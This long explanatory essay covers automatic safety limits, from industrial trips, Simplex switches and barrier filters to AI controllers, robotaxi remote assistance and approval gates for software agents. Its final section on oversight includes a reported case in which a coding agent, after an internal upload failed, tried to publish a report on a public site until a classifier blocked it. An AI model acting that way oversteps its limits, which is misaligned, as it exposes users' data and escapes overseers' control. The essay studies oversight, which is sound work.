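An interlock blocks a command that would be dangerous at that moment. For example, a lift's doors stay shut while it is moving, even if someone presses the button to open them. A trip acts on the plant itself, for example by closing a valve or cutting the power when a measurement passes a set limit. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, interlocks inherently reset themselves, but a trip shouldn't do so without good reason. Requiring a manual reset gives someone a chance to find out why the trip acted before the plant restarts.

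Chemical plants and fuel depots build their trips into a safety shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves. This system has to be separate from the ordinary controller because a fault in that controller may cause the danger. For example, a fuel tank's level gauge might stick once in 10 years and mislead the ordinary controller. An alarm with its own sensor calls an operator, who fails to stop the overflow 1 time in 10. A separate switch that closes the inlet valve fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years (10 × 10 × 100). If the alarm relies on the same gauge as the controller, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years, and if the switch does too, it overflows once in 10 years.

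The operator's failure rate in this example is the one HSE assumes for a well-designed system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* therefore treats an alarm that a person answers as reducing risk by up to a factor of 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might improve the failure rate to 1 in 100, but a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction has to meet the standards for a safety shutdown system, with the operator counted as one of its parts. Singapore's Ministry of Manpower normally applies the same tenfold cap to the ordinary control system.

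A trip may go unused for years, and it can break in that time without any visible effect. If a switch breaks once in 50 years on average, it is out of order about 1% of the time when engineers test it every year and about 9% of the time when they test it every 10 years.

In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England overflowed despite two protections. The Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield* describes a gauge that let employees monitor the filling and an independent switch that should have stopped it automatically. From about 3 a.m. the gauge showed the same level while petrol kept flowing in at 550 cubic metres an hour, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). The tank should have been full by 5.20 a.m., but the pumping continued and the escaping vapour exploded. IChemE, the professional body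 for chemical engineers, records 43 minor injuries and about 2,000 people evacuated. Nobody died, probably because few people were at work early on a Sunday.

The gauge had stuck repeatedly since August. The switch needed a padlock to hold one of its levers in the working position, but Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reports that the supplier had not passed on this requirement. The staff had more than two hours, plenty of time to act, but the gauge reading was wrong. The switch was independent of the gauge, as it should have been, but it was already out of order.

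### The Simplex architecture

Cutting the power makes many plants safe, but it would make an aircraft crash. The Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier, hands the plant to a second controller instead. It has an advanced controller that performs well but that nobody can fully check, a simple controller that engineers have verified, a monitor and a switch. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the procedure, which repeats many times a second:

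1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the plant would reach a moment later.
3. The monitor checks whether the simple controller could keep the plant safe from that state.
4. If it could, the switch lets the command through. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over at once, while recovery is still possible.
5. When the plant is safely away from the limit, the switch returns control to the advanced controller.

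The plant starts in a recoverable state, and each step either leads to another recoverable state or is part of a recovery, so the guarantee holds no matter how badly the advanced controller behaves. Engineers can therefore replace that controller without repeating the proof.

Step 3 requires checking whether the system can still avoid a failure, not only whether one has already happened. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which hasn't hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

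Engineers can calculate the recoverable states in advance and store them as a region. The check is then quick, but for complicated plants the region is hard to calculate and usually leaves out many safe states. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes this problem with fixed ellipsoids, a common choice of shape. Alternatively, the system can simulate the recovery at every step. A simulation can account for new obstacles or a changed load, but its errors grow the further ahead it predicts. Simulating at every step also allows the use of a simple, unverified controller, because the system can store the last recovery plan that passed the check and follow it if the next one fails.

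If the switch returns control to the advanced controller as soon as the plant is back in the safe region, that controller may push the plant straight out again, causing the two controllers to alternate rapidly. This wears out machinery and jolts passengers. Designers can prevent it by delaying the return until the plant meets a stricter condition, or until a person has assessed the problem.

### Control barrier functions

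A switch does nothing until the last moment and then intervenes fully. A control barrier function makes gradual correction possible. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A safety filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The constant γ limits how quickly the plant may use up its margin, h. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. The fastest decline allowed is h(0)e^(−γt), which never reaches zero, so a plant that starts with a margin always keeps some of it.

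Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, built this kind of condition into an optimisation that a computer can solve in real time, with cars in mind. In a filter, the computer looks for the allowed command closest to the proposed one:

minimise (u − u_proposed)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a suitable function is

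h = d − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and a the hardest braking the car can manage. The second term is the stopping distance, so h is the room left over. If the car accelerates at u, with negative values for braking, then d shrinks at the rate v, and

dh/dt = −v − vu/a = −v(1 + u/a)

Putting this into the condition gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

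u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. With γ set to 1 per second, the filter sets these limits at that speed:

| Distance to obstacle | Room left over, h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 35 m | +6 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 40 m | 15 m | −2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 5 m | −6 m/s² |
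| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |
| 20 m | −5 m | −10 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver |

A driver trying to hold a steady speed notices nothing until the car is 45 metres from the obstacle, when it begins to slow gently. A Simplex switch with full braking as its backup would not intervene until 25 metres. If braking starts only at 20 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 32 kilometres per hour even with full braking.

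A higher γ makes the filter act later. At 0.5 it starts slowing this car at 65 metres, and at 2 it starts at 35 metres. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter designed for industry with one such setting, so that engineers can adjust how early it acts.

The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own programs on its small robots over the internet, uses barrier functions to prevent collisions. Checking every program beforehand would take its staff far too long. The barrier functions need only the robots' positions and the movements the program has requested.

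### The Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters is a Simplex system in which the pilot is the unverified controller. It has one recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Its computer continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

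In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. At about the third call the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had seen the danger and knew what to do, but could only radio the student, who was unconscious.

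The designers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, the second that it not interfere, and only the third that it prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably make pilots turn the system off, leaving them without its protection.

In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would regard as interference by having them fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and start an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. From the results, the designers decided that the system should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when the manoeuvre would still work. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Acting this late also leaves almost no time for a warning, since drivers in takeover experiments needed an average of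 2.7 seconds to respond to one.

The system also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre, and when any subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying. The manoeuvre is the one pilots learn in training, so they recognise it when it happens. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had almost none of these features. It acted repeatedly on one faulty sensor, and pilots did not know it existed.

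Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* more recently counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The same article reports that Israel will fit the system to its F-16s. The US Navy is to begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week.

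These counts come from the system's developers and users, but some of the cases are hard to doubt. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada. The system pulled one aircraft up at about 2,600 feet and the other at 4,000, and both pilots regained consciousness during the recovery. The system's first save, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, is less clear-cut, because that pilot was in a steep dive to fire at a target and might have pulled up unaided.

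A count of saves is also not enough to calculate the system's failure rate, which would require the number of needless activations and the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground. The laboratory says that flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The 98% figure is an estimate of what the system can do, and a dozen or so saves are too few to confirm it.

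### Filters around learned controllers

An AI controller that learned by trial and error is well suited to be the advanced controller in a Simplex system, because it may perform well even though nobody can prove what it will do. Penalising unsafe actions during training instead doesn't guarantee safety afterwards, so recent work puts filters around such controllers. In much of this work, the filter is also learned.

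*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) adds a filter to a robot hand's existing controller without retraining the controller. The filter receives each proposed movement and adds a correction, and its training favors small corrections. Training the filter took about four hours, so a laboratory could add one to a finished controller quickly.

However, leaving the controller unchanged can reduce performance. *FAITH* (2026) found that a controller that had not learned to work with its filter did its task less well. The filter was still necessary, because the controller scored only 21.5% for safety in one test without it. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot controllers with the same filter they will use later, so they learn tactics that avoid needless corrections. If the filter can't find a safe action close to the proposed one, it uses a learned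 fallback.

In many systems, a safety filter that froze the plant would never break a limit, so counting violations is not enough to evaluate a filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also measures how much its filter changes the proposed commands, by summing the squared differences between them and the executed ones. The filter learns without a model of the plant, but keeps the form of a small optimisation problem rather than an ordinary neural network.

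Learning makes filters possible for machines too complicated for engineers to analyse by hand, but it weakens the original case for Simplex, which was that people could check the simple part completely. In a test of *FAITH*, a controller trained with a fixed, learned filter scored 100% for safety. But even 100 test runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%, and commercial aviation requires failures that could cause a catastrophe to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Wabersich and colleagues use learning more cautiously, to speed up a filter whose exact version has a proof, and they say the proof doesn't extend to the learned approximation.

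### What limits cannot do

A guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. If the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop, but the filter first intervenes 45 metres from the obstacle. Even with the hardest possible braking from that point, the car hits the obstacle at 23 kilometres per hour. With the Simplex switch at 25 metres, it hits at 51 kilometres per hour.

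The designer can assume the road is always wet, but the filter will then limit speed more than necessary on dry days. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead could safely travel at 91 kilometres per hour on a dry road, but the filter would hold the car to 64. It is better to measure the grip, if a sensor can do it reliably.

Sometimes no command satisfies every limit. One limit might require a car to brake at 6 metres per second squared or more to miss an obstacle, while another allows no more than 3 so that the car behind can stop. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that can rule out such conflicts in advance, but only for a simple class of systems. Otherwise the designer has to decide which limit takes priority. One aircraft is designed to deal with the most urgent danger first, so it might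 leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from finishing its task. If a robot's goal lies directly behind a pillar, the filter may cancel the forward part of each command, leaving no motion at all, and the robot stays stuck in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these unwanted resting points, along with cases where the machine circles endlessly. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) presents a method that reduces the problem by adjusting the controller and filter together.

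Filters also add cost and more parts that can fail. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller could do the whole job.

Most importantly, someone has to define the unsafe states in terms of quantities the system can measure. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of this work as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in checking autonomous systems. Uber's car in Tempe detected Elaine Herzberg but did not predict that she would cross its path. A braking filter that relied on the same prediction would not have braked, because it would have registered no obstacle in the car's path.

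Many harms have no measurable quantity, like distance or speed, that can be used in h. Permissions can stop a software agent from opening a customer database, but no sensor measures whether an email it is allowed to send will mislead a customer.

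## AI as the controller of physical systems

Automatic limits allow engineers to run a plant with a controller that nobody can fully check, including one that has learned its behaviour from data. Over the past decade such controllers have taken over work that operators used to do by hand. The role left to operators has depended largely on how much time there was to act.

### From advice to control

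Google's data centres were an early case. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict how much energy a change in the cooling equipment would save. The system recommended settings, operators decided whether to apply them, and the energy used for cooling fell by up to 40%. But applying the recommendations by hand took a lot of effort, so in 2018 Google let the system act by itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings with the lowest predicted energy use that met safety constraints written by the operators. It sent these settings to the data centre's ordinary control system, which checked them against its own limits. Operators could return to the conventional controls at any time, and they had time to do so because temperatures in a large building change over minutes.

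Nobody can override a plasma controller in the same way. A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, in place. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that a neural network trained in a simulator had controlled the 19 coils of a real tokamak, adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second. It sent 2,000 sets of commands in the 0.2 seconds a trained person needs to react. A conventional controller started each plasma, and control switched to the network at a set time. Before each run, the researchers chose the shape the plasma should take and decided what to reward in training. They studied the results afterward.

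### Chemical plants and power grids

Chemical plants have long used automatic controllers for most of their valves, but operators still adjust some by hand because the process responds in ways that ordinary controllers handle badly. In early 2022, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let a learned controller run part of a distillation column for 35 consecutive days, replacing operators who had set the valves by hand. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller permanently in 2023, and the companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. In 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco deployed several such controllers to work together in a gas plant. Operators still set the targets and watch the process, and the plant's safety shutdown system stays separate, as it would with any other controller.

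Grid operators have adopted AI more cautiously. Automatic systems have adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds for decades, while people decide which lines to switch, which generators to call on and how to respond to a failure. Learned systems mostly advise these human operators. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated network working. In one, an agent had to warn a human operator when it predicted that it would fail. Each warning used up part of a limited budget of the operator's attention, so an agent that warned constantly would have none left for a real emergency. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of generative AI for the more modest task of reading equipment outage reports.

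An AI that advises a human operator suits a power grid better than it would suit a tokamak. A power line can often carry too much current for several minutes before it overheats, so the operator has time to read a recommendation and test it in a simulator. But a wrong switching decision can overload other lines and black out a region. Reviewing the AI's advice becomes harder as grids grow more complex and operators must handle more alerts in the same few minutes.

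### Robotaxis that ask for advice

A robotaxi cannot wait for a person to approve each movement, but it sometimes encounters a situation it cannot interpret. Most companies use remote assistance rather than remote driving in these situations. The car requests advice from a person elsewhere but continues to drive itself.

In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they do this. Suppose a robotaxi finds unfamiliar traffic controls at a pickup point. In the procedure that Motional described, it goes through these steps:

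1. The car stops safely and sends the remote assistant its sensor data and a proposed plan.
2. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area.
3. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors show at that moment.
4. It carries out the manoeuvre if it judges this safe, and otherwise stays where it is.
5. If remote advice cannot solve the problem, the company may send someone to the car.

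Other companies handle the first step differently. According to Waymo's letter to the senator, its cars also request help when they could proceed confidently without it, and they keep making decisions while they wait. The cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before anyone answers. Aurora's self-driving trucks are designed to remain safe even if no answer comes. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives pulling off the freeway as an example of their fallback.

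The delays appear in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report based on the companies' letters and later correspondence.

| Company | One-way delay | What the remote person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Answer questions and suggest paths |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | Suggest or approve driving choices |
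| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Approve or suggest plans |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Help resolve unusual situations |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Assess the scene and suggest paths |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Give information and advice |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Advise, nudge the car, or as a last resort drive it at up to 10 mph |

Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 the company had used it only in training.

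Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts in a dangerous situation, and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. That is a good reason for Tesla's remote drivers to drive slowly. It is a weaker objection to remote advice, because the car handles the fast control loop itself and the assistant takes much longer to think than the signal takes to travel. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". If it takes 5 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 7 metres, and the extra 0.1 seconds each way to an overseas centre adds less than 30 centimetres. Advice will often be slightly out of date wherever the assistant is, so safety depends on whether the car can recognise bad advice.

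All seven companies told the senator that it can. However, the report describes a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but when it asks for help because it cannot interpret the scene, it has less to check the answer against and so can act on the person's mistake.

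### How many people and how many questions

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any one time in February 2026, according to its *Advice not control* (2026). Its fleet then had 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. About half the assistants were in the Philippines, while a specialist team in the United States handled collisions and other complicated events.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request help, but Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on the rate. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week. The cars drove about 4 million miles a week, which allows 10.6 seconds per mile. If answering a question takes 20 seconds, assistants could have answered at most one every 1.9 miles on average. The real rate may be far lower, since assistants also have other tasks and spend time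 waiting. The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant therefore doesn't measure how independent the cars are.

Waymo told Senator Markey that requests for remote help per mile had fallen substantially, but that their raw number is a poor measure of the car's performance because the car resolves most of them alone. That objection is fair, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the car's plan, which would exclude the requests the car resolved alone. No company disclosed that either. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. Because these figures are shares of the total, they show that the cars' difficulties changed, but not that the cars requested help less often.

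Averages also don't show what happens when many cars need help at once. At 20 seconds per answer, 70 assistants can handle 210 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars send requests at once, the last one waits almost 5 minutes. Something similar happened in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first, and the surge of requests left cars stopped in the road in a fallback state, together blocking traffic.

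Senator Edward J. Markey's office has said he will introduce a bill that would set standards for assistants' location, qualifications and delay, and require reporting. The reporting would help most in determining how much the cars depend on people.

### When the car does not know that it needs help

Remote assistants don't watch the cars continuously, so they avoid the long, uneventful watches that made Mackworth's volunteers less vigilant. But the car's software has to detect when the car needs assistance. If it misclassifies a closed lane as open, that error won't trigger a request for help.

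In autumn 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. One car also drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted the company's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all its markets. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

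Waymo's recall covered all 4,488 of its cars, and the remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. A second recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already corrected that fault with a software update.

Here people acted as the slowest loop, reviewing results and changing what the controller was allowed to do. The correction took up to six weeks from the first incident. That was quick enough to prevent injuries this time, but it would not have been if the first car had hit a road worker. Because the cars share software, one fault can affect every car, but people can also take every car off the freeway with one decision. The incidents don't show whether the cars are safer than people overall. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which could be true even if the fleet still handles one kind of road badly.

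### Agency as authority over the controller

Waymo's engineers decided when its cars would stop using freeways. An AI could also make this kind of decision, choosing how it controls a plant as well as what to do next. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) defines an AI's agency as its authority over the parts of the control system. The paper considers which parts the designer fixes, which the AI can select from a list, and which it can create while the plant is running, and it distinguishes five levels of agency.

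| Level | What the AI may change | What this adds to the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; it follows rules that the designer fixed | Nothing new |
| 2 | Parameters such as gains, within a fixed structure | Behaviour that varies over time |
| 3 | Which controller, goal or tool to use, from an approved list | Switching, and delay while it decides |
| 4 | How modules such as estimators, planners and safety filters fit together | A structure that changes, with new internal states |
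| 5 | Goals and architectures themselves, within limits set from outside | A control law that changes with the goal |

The levels measure authority rather than skill. A plasma controller whose network stays fixed during a run belongs near the bottom, however difficult its task, because it cannot change its own parameters or goal.

At Level 2 a controller that would be stable with any one setting can become unstable as the settings change. Eslami and Yu simulate a weight on a spring whose controller adjusts its gain K while the weight moves. If x is the distance from rest, the motion and the adjustment follow

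d²x/dt² + 0.5 dx/dt + (1 + K)x = 0

dK/dt = −γx²

The weight settles when adaptation is slow (γ = 0.5) but flies off when it is fast (γ = 10). This is because K can only fall in these equations, and once it drops below −1, the term that pulls the weight back starts to push it away. With slow adaptation, the motion dies out before K gets that low. Limiting how fast K may change would help, but requiring K to stay above −1 would address the cause more directly.

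From Level 3 upwards, the AI may consult tools, compare strategies or exchange messages before it acts, which adds delay. If this takes 5 seconds, the delay rule limits the gain of an integrating loop to 0.31 per second. An AI that reasons for longer may therefore control a fast plant worse, even if it chooses better actions.

At Level 4, the AI can insert a new module into the loop, and the module may have memory that affects the plant. At Level 5, it can change the criteria for good control. In a common design, the controller minimises a weighted sum of error and effort, so an AI that gives error more weight will generally also calculate a new gain. People keep control by defining which goals and designs the AI may generate.

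### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

Eslami and Yu's main example concerns Level 3. The plant has two changing quantities, which together make up its state x. An agent can choose between two controllers, one meant to bring the state to zero and the other meant to make an output follow a target. For stability only the movement around the resting point matters, so both can be written as a rule that multiplies the current state by a matrix to give the next one:

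x(next) = A x

For the first controller, called regulation, and the second, called tracking, the matrices are approximately

A_reg = [−2.016, 2.766; −1.758, 1.983]

A_trk = [−0.891, 1.883; −1.196, 1.541]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The spectral radius of a matrix is the size of its largest eigenvalue. It gives the factor by which the state grows or shrinks per step in the long run, so a loop is stable if the radius is below 1. The eigenvalues λ solve

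λ² + 0.033λ + 0.865 = 0 for regulation

λ² − 0.650λ + 0.878 = 0 for tracking

Each equation has a pair of complex solutions whose magnitude is the square root of the constant term, which gives 0.93 and 0.94. Both values are below 1, so disturbances die away if the agent keeps either controller.

Now suppose the agent alternates between them at every step. Two steps multiply the state by

A_reg A_trk = [−1.510, 0.467; −0.804, −0.254]

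whose eigenvalues solve

λ² + 1.764λ + 0.759 = 0

The solutions are −1.019 and −0.744, so the radius over two steps is about 1.02. The state eventually grows by 1.9% every two steps and doubles about every 73 steps. With either controller alone, it would shrink to less than a thousandth of its initial size in 120 steps.

The first two steps show how this happens. In the simulation, the state starts at (2, −1.2), with a length of 2.3. One step of regulation increases the length to 9.4. A second step of regulation would reduce it to 1.9, slightly below its starting value, but if the agent switches to tracking, the second step reduces it only to 4.6. Each controller makes large swings that its own next step corrects, and switching interrupts that correction.

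The example is artificial. The plant would settle without a controller, with a radius of 0.92, faster than with either controller, and the published gains do not minimise the cost functions that Eslami and Yu state. The example therefore doesn't show that the best controllers for these two goals would conflict. But the instability does follow from the matrices, which is enough to prove that stable parts can form an unstable system.

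A person who oversees such an agent could easily miss this. Suppose the agent asks permission for every change of controller, and an engineer correctly confirms each time that the new controller is stable. The engineer would still approve the whole sequence that makes the state grow. The engineer therefore also has to examine the rule the agent uses to choose when to switch and to which controller.

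### Limits on how often an agent may change its mind

One remedy is a minimum dwell time, which makes the agent keep each controller for at least a set number of steps. Eslami and Yu compare switching at every step with switching every eight steps, which lets the state settle. With their matrices, regular alternation becomes stable even at a dwell time of two steps, where the radius over a full four-step cycle is 0.76.

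An agent might not switch regularly, so a designer needs a dwell time that works for any sequence. Suppose a controller can temporarily enlarge the state by a factor of up to C before its long-run shrinkage, λ per step, takes over. After n steps the state is at most Cλⁿ times its original size, so every stay shrinks it if

n > ln C / ln(1/λ)

For regulation, the more demanding of the two controllers, C is about 4.65 and λ is 0.93, which gives 21.1, so 22 steps are enough in whatever order the agent switches controllers. This simple bound is cautious, and an agent that picks the wrong controller must keep it for all 22 steps. A designer may want to let an emergency fallback interrupt the dwell time, but the agent must then stay in the fallback long enough to prevent rapid switching from returning.

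Dwell times help only if each architecture is stable by itself. In Eslami and Yu's Level 4 example, the agent alternates between direct control and a longer pipeline with an estimator and an extra module. The state grows much more when each architecture stays active for eight steps than when they alternate at every step, because the longer pipeline has more time to amplify it. A minimum dwell time would make that system worse. The engineer has to test each architecture first and then the switching between them.

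At Level 2, the corresponding remedy is to limit the rate of adaptation so that parameters change slowly compared with the plant. Delays need a separate analysis, based on the longest time the agent might take to decide. At Level 5, engineers cannot test every combination in advance, because the agent may create new options after the tests. They would need a check that runs before each new design takes effect and covers both the new design and the change from the old one.

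Human instructions can also cause switching. Eslami and Yu represent a command as the intended message plus an error in how the AI interprets it. An operator who tells a plant's controller to "take it easy for a while" might mean less output or gentler corrections, and the AI may choose a different goal for each interpretation. If the operator rephrases the request several times, the AI could change controllers each time, so a dwell time must also apply to changes that people request.

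Eslami and Yu support these ideas with models and simulations but leave general stability guarantees for future work. Such guarantees already exist for some simpler adaptive and switched systems. For an agent that adapts, switches and rearranges its own controller all at once, engineers would have to prove stability for that combination or limit the agent's authority to the parts they can analyse.

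## Human oversight of software agents

Software agents mostly act on files, databases and messages, and most of this work can wait for a person. Developers can therefore give an agent approval gates, where it must stop until someone approves its next action. As with the move-and-wait strategy for remote arms, the person's delay no longer threatens stability, but it makes the job take longer. If an agent needs 20 minutes for a job and waits an average of 3 minutes at each of 40 gates, the job takes 20 + 40 × 3 = 140 minutes. Anyone who uses an agent to save time has a good reason to remove the gates or approve actions without checking them.

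Gates are part of the harness, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and permissions. The same model can therefore be closely supervised in one harness and barely supervised in another. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the harness, the environment and the person who delegates the work as one system.

### Seven places to act in one task

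Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for 24 months and then email their owners. Of the shop's 50,000 accounts, 3,000 qualify. The deletion tool measures inactivity in days, but the agent enters 24, so the command will delete the 38,000 accounts that nobody has used for 24 days.

| Where the person acts | What they see | How long they have | What they cannot catch |
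|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal and permissions | The request and the list of tools | As long as they like | Problems they did not foresee |
| Approving the plan | A summary of the intended steps | As long as they like, while the agent waits | Wrong details in later commands; departures from the plan |
| Approving a single action | One command | As long as they like, while the agent waits | Harm that builds up over many acceptable commands |
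| Watching | Actions as they scroll past | Until the next action takes effect | Anything faster than they can read |
| Interrupting | Whatever they have noticed so far | Until the harmful action finishes | Actions already complete |
| Reviewing the result | The finished work and the agent's report | Until someone uses the work | Side effects outside the result |
| Investigating afterwards | Logs, complaints and damage | Days or weeks | Anything the log left out |

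The agent plans to delete accounts idle for 24 months and email the owners, which is what the manager wants. But when it calls the deletion tool, it enters 24 as the argument, and the tool counts in days. Someone who reviews only the plan can't see this mistake. Someone who approves the command sees a number that matches the request, and will object only if they know which unit the tool uses. The approval step would work far better if it also showed how many accounts the command would delete.

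Watching the agent is little help here, because the deletion may take only a second. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not prove that control is effective. The manager may be able to restore the accounts from a backup, but nobody can recall 38,000 emails, so an agent that asks for approval after sending them is only notifying the manager.

The manager could have prevented this by limiting the agent's permissions at the start, for example by requiring it to ask before deleting more than 5,000 accounts. Such a limit works even when nobody is watching the agent, but only if someone has anticipated the need for it.

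### What people do at the gates

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, and an attentive person would have approved them too, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

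In a controlled test, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's classifier, an automatic check that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

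The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers failed more than 8 times in 10, whereas HSE assumes that an operator answering an alarm fails 1 time in 10. The comparison is a little unfair to the testers, because almost every permission request is routine, while an alarm should sound only when something is wrong.

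About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people, but a decline over a session would fit the older vigilance experiments.

The testers were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own code might do better. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It gives no figure for safe commands that the classifier blocked by mistake, and without one the catch rate is hard to interpret, because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

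Users treat plans differently from commands and reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They may examine plans more closely because plans are rarer and easier to read. They may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which has little to do with safety.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off. In August 2026 the company made a classifier the default on several of its plans. The classifier allows commands that look safe and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the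 user decided what to do next.

When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the person about each action. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review any high-stakes changes the agent makes to live systems.

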